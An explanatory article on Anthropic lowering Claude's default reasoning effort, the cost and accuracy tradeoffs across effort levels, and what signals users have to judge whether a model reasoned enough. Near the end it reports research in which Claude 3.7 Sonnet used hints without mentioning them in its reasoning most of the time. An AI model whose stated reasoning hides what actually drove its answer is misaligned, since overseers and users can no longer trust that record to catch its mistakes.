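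Anthropic has promised broader evaluations and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable. It also said that more employees would use the exact version that customers receive.

### The case for less reasoning

Anthropic had practical reasons to lower the default. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen, and the long traces quickly used up customers' allowances. Medium effort avoided the longest delays and let customers do more work within their allowances. Users could still choose high effort in Claude Code, although Nolan reports that some users of Anthropic's other products could not.

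Critics suspected that a shortage of computing power was the real reason. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to cope with demand. In the postmortem, Anthropic called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff", because users said they would rather start with more intelligence and choose less effort for simple tasks.

The amount of reasoning worth paying for depends on the task. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) gives scores and costs for two of Anthropic's models at the lowest and highest effort levels.

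| Test and model | Low effort | Max effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks, Claude Fable 5 | 11.5%, $5.35 per task | 30.9%, $19.00 per task |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 | about 53%, $0.30 per question | about 61%, $2.23 per question |

If maximum effort counts as full reasoning, the lost-correct risk of low effort is at least the difference in accuracy, which is 19.4% on the programming tasks and about 8% on the exam. But on the exam, the last step up to maximum effort cost 46% more and gained about half a point, which is within the variation between runs. On LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, a group of cost-saving changes that included low effort cut thinking tokens by about 84% and changed accuracy by less than a point.

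Martin warns that too much effort adds cost and delay and can make an answer worse, while too little makes Claude stop before it has enough evidence. Martin writes that an answer produced with too little effort "looks finished, but it's built on partial information," for example because Claude used the first search result instead of the third or skipped a check.

A lower effort setting on a newer model can still be an improvement. Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort on a coding benchmark, at a third of the cost. According to Anthropic's current developer guide, medium effort is again the default for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, while most other models default to high.

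High effort makes Claude more likely to think on a given request, but the guide also states that no effort level guarantees it. Claude can skip thinking even at the two highest levels, particularly when a request only processes the result of a tool, as most requests in long coding sessions do. It also tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer.

### What a user would need to see

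Users can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model stopped too soon, because it might have given the same answer after more reasoning. The information available to them only partly answers that question.

| Information | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The effort or thinking level | what the user or company requested | how much the model reasoned on this turn |
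| The number of reasoning tokens | whether the model skipped reasoning | whether more would have changed the answer |
| The reasoning or a summary of it | whether the model appears to have checked a fact | what actually determined the answer |
| Repeated runs at both settings, compared with the right answer | whether more reasoning helps on this question | how often the problem occurs elsewhere |

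Anthropic and Google already give developers a separate count of the reasoning tokens in each response. With that count, Laurenzo could have distinguished hidden reasoning from missing reasoning. A count of zero on a turn that states a specific fact would be a useful warning, although many simple requests need no reasoning.

Several people who replied to Cherny wanted to see the reasoning itself, because they used it to catch mistakes and interrupt the model. That reasoning is an imperfect record, though. One reply quoted Anthropic research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints, but the hints appeared in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average.

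Running a question again with more reasoning is the most direct test, but a single rerun proves little. If a model is right half the time at either setting, a wrong answer will be followed by a right one half the time by chance. A user would need 20 to 25 runs at each setting to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 90% one with reasonable reliability. In a coding session, every run would also have to start from the same files and conversation.

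Few users will do that for one suspicious answer. The company can do it far more easily by running full reasoning on a sample of live requests. It can then publish how often the answer changes, and post a dated notice whenever it changes a default.
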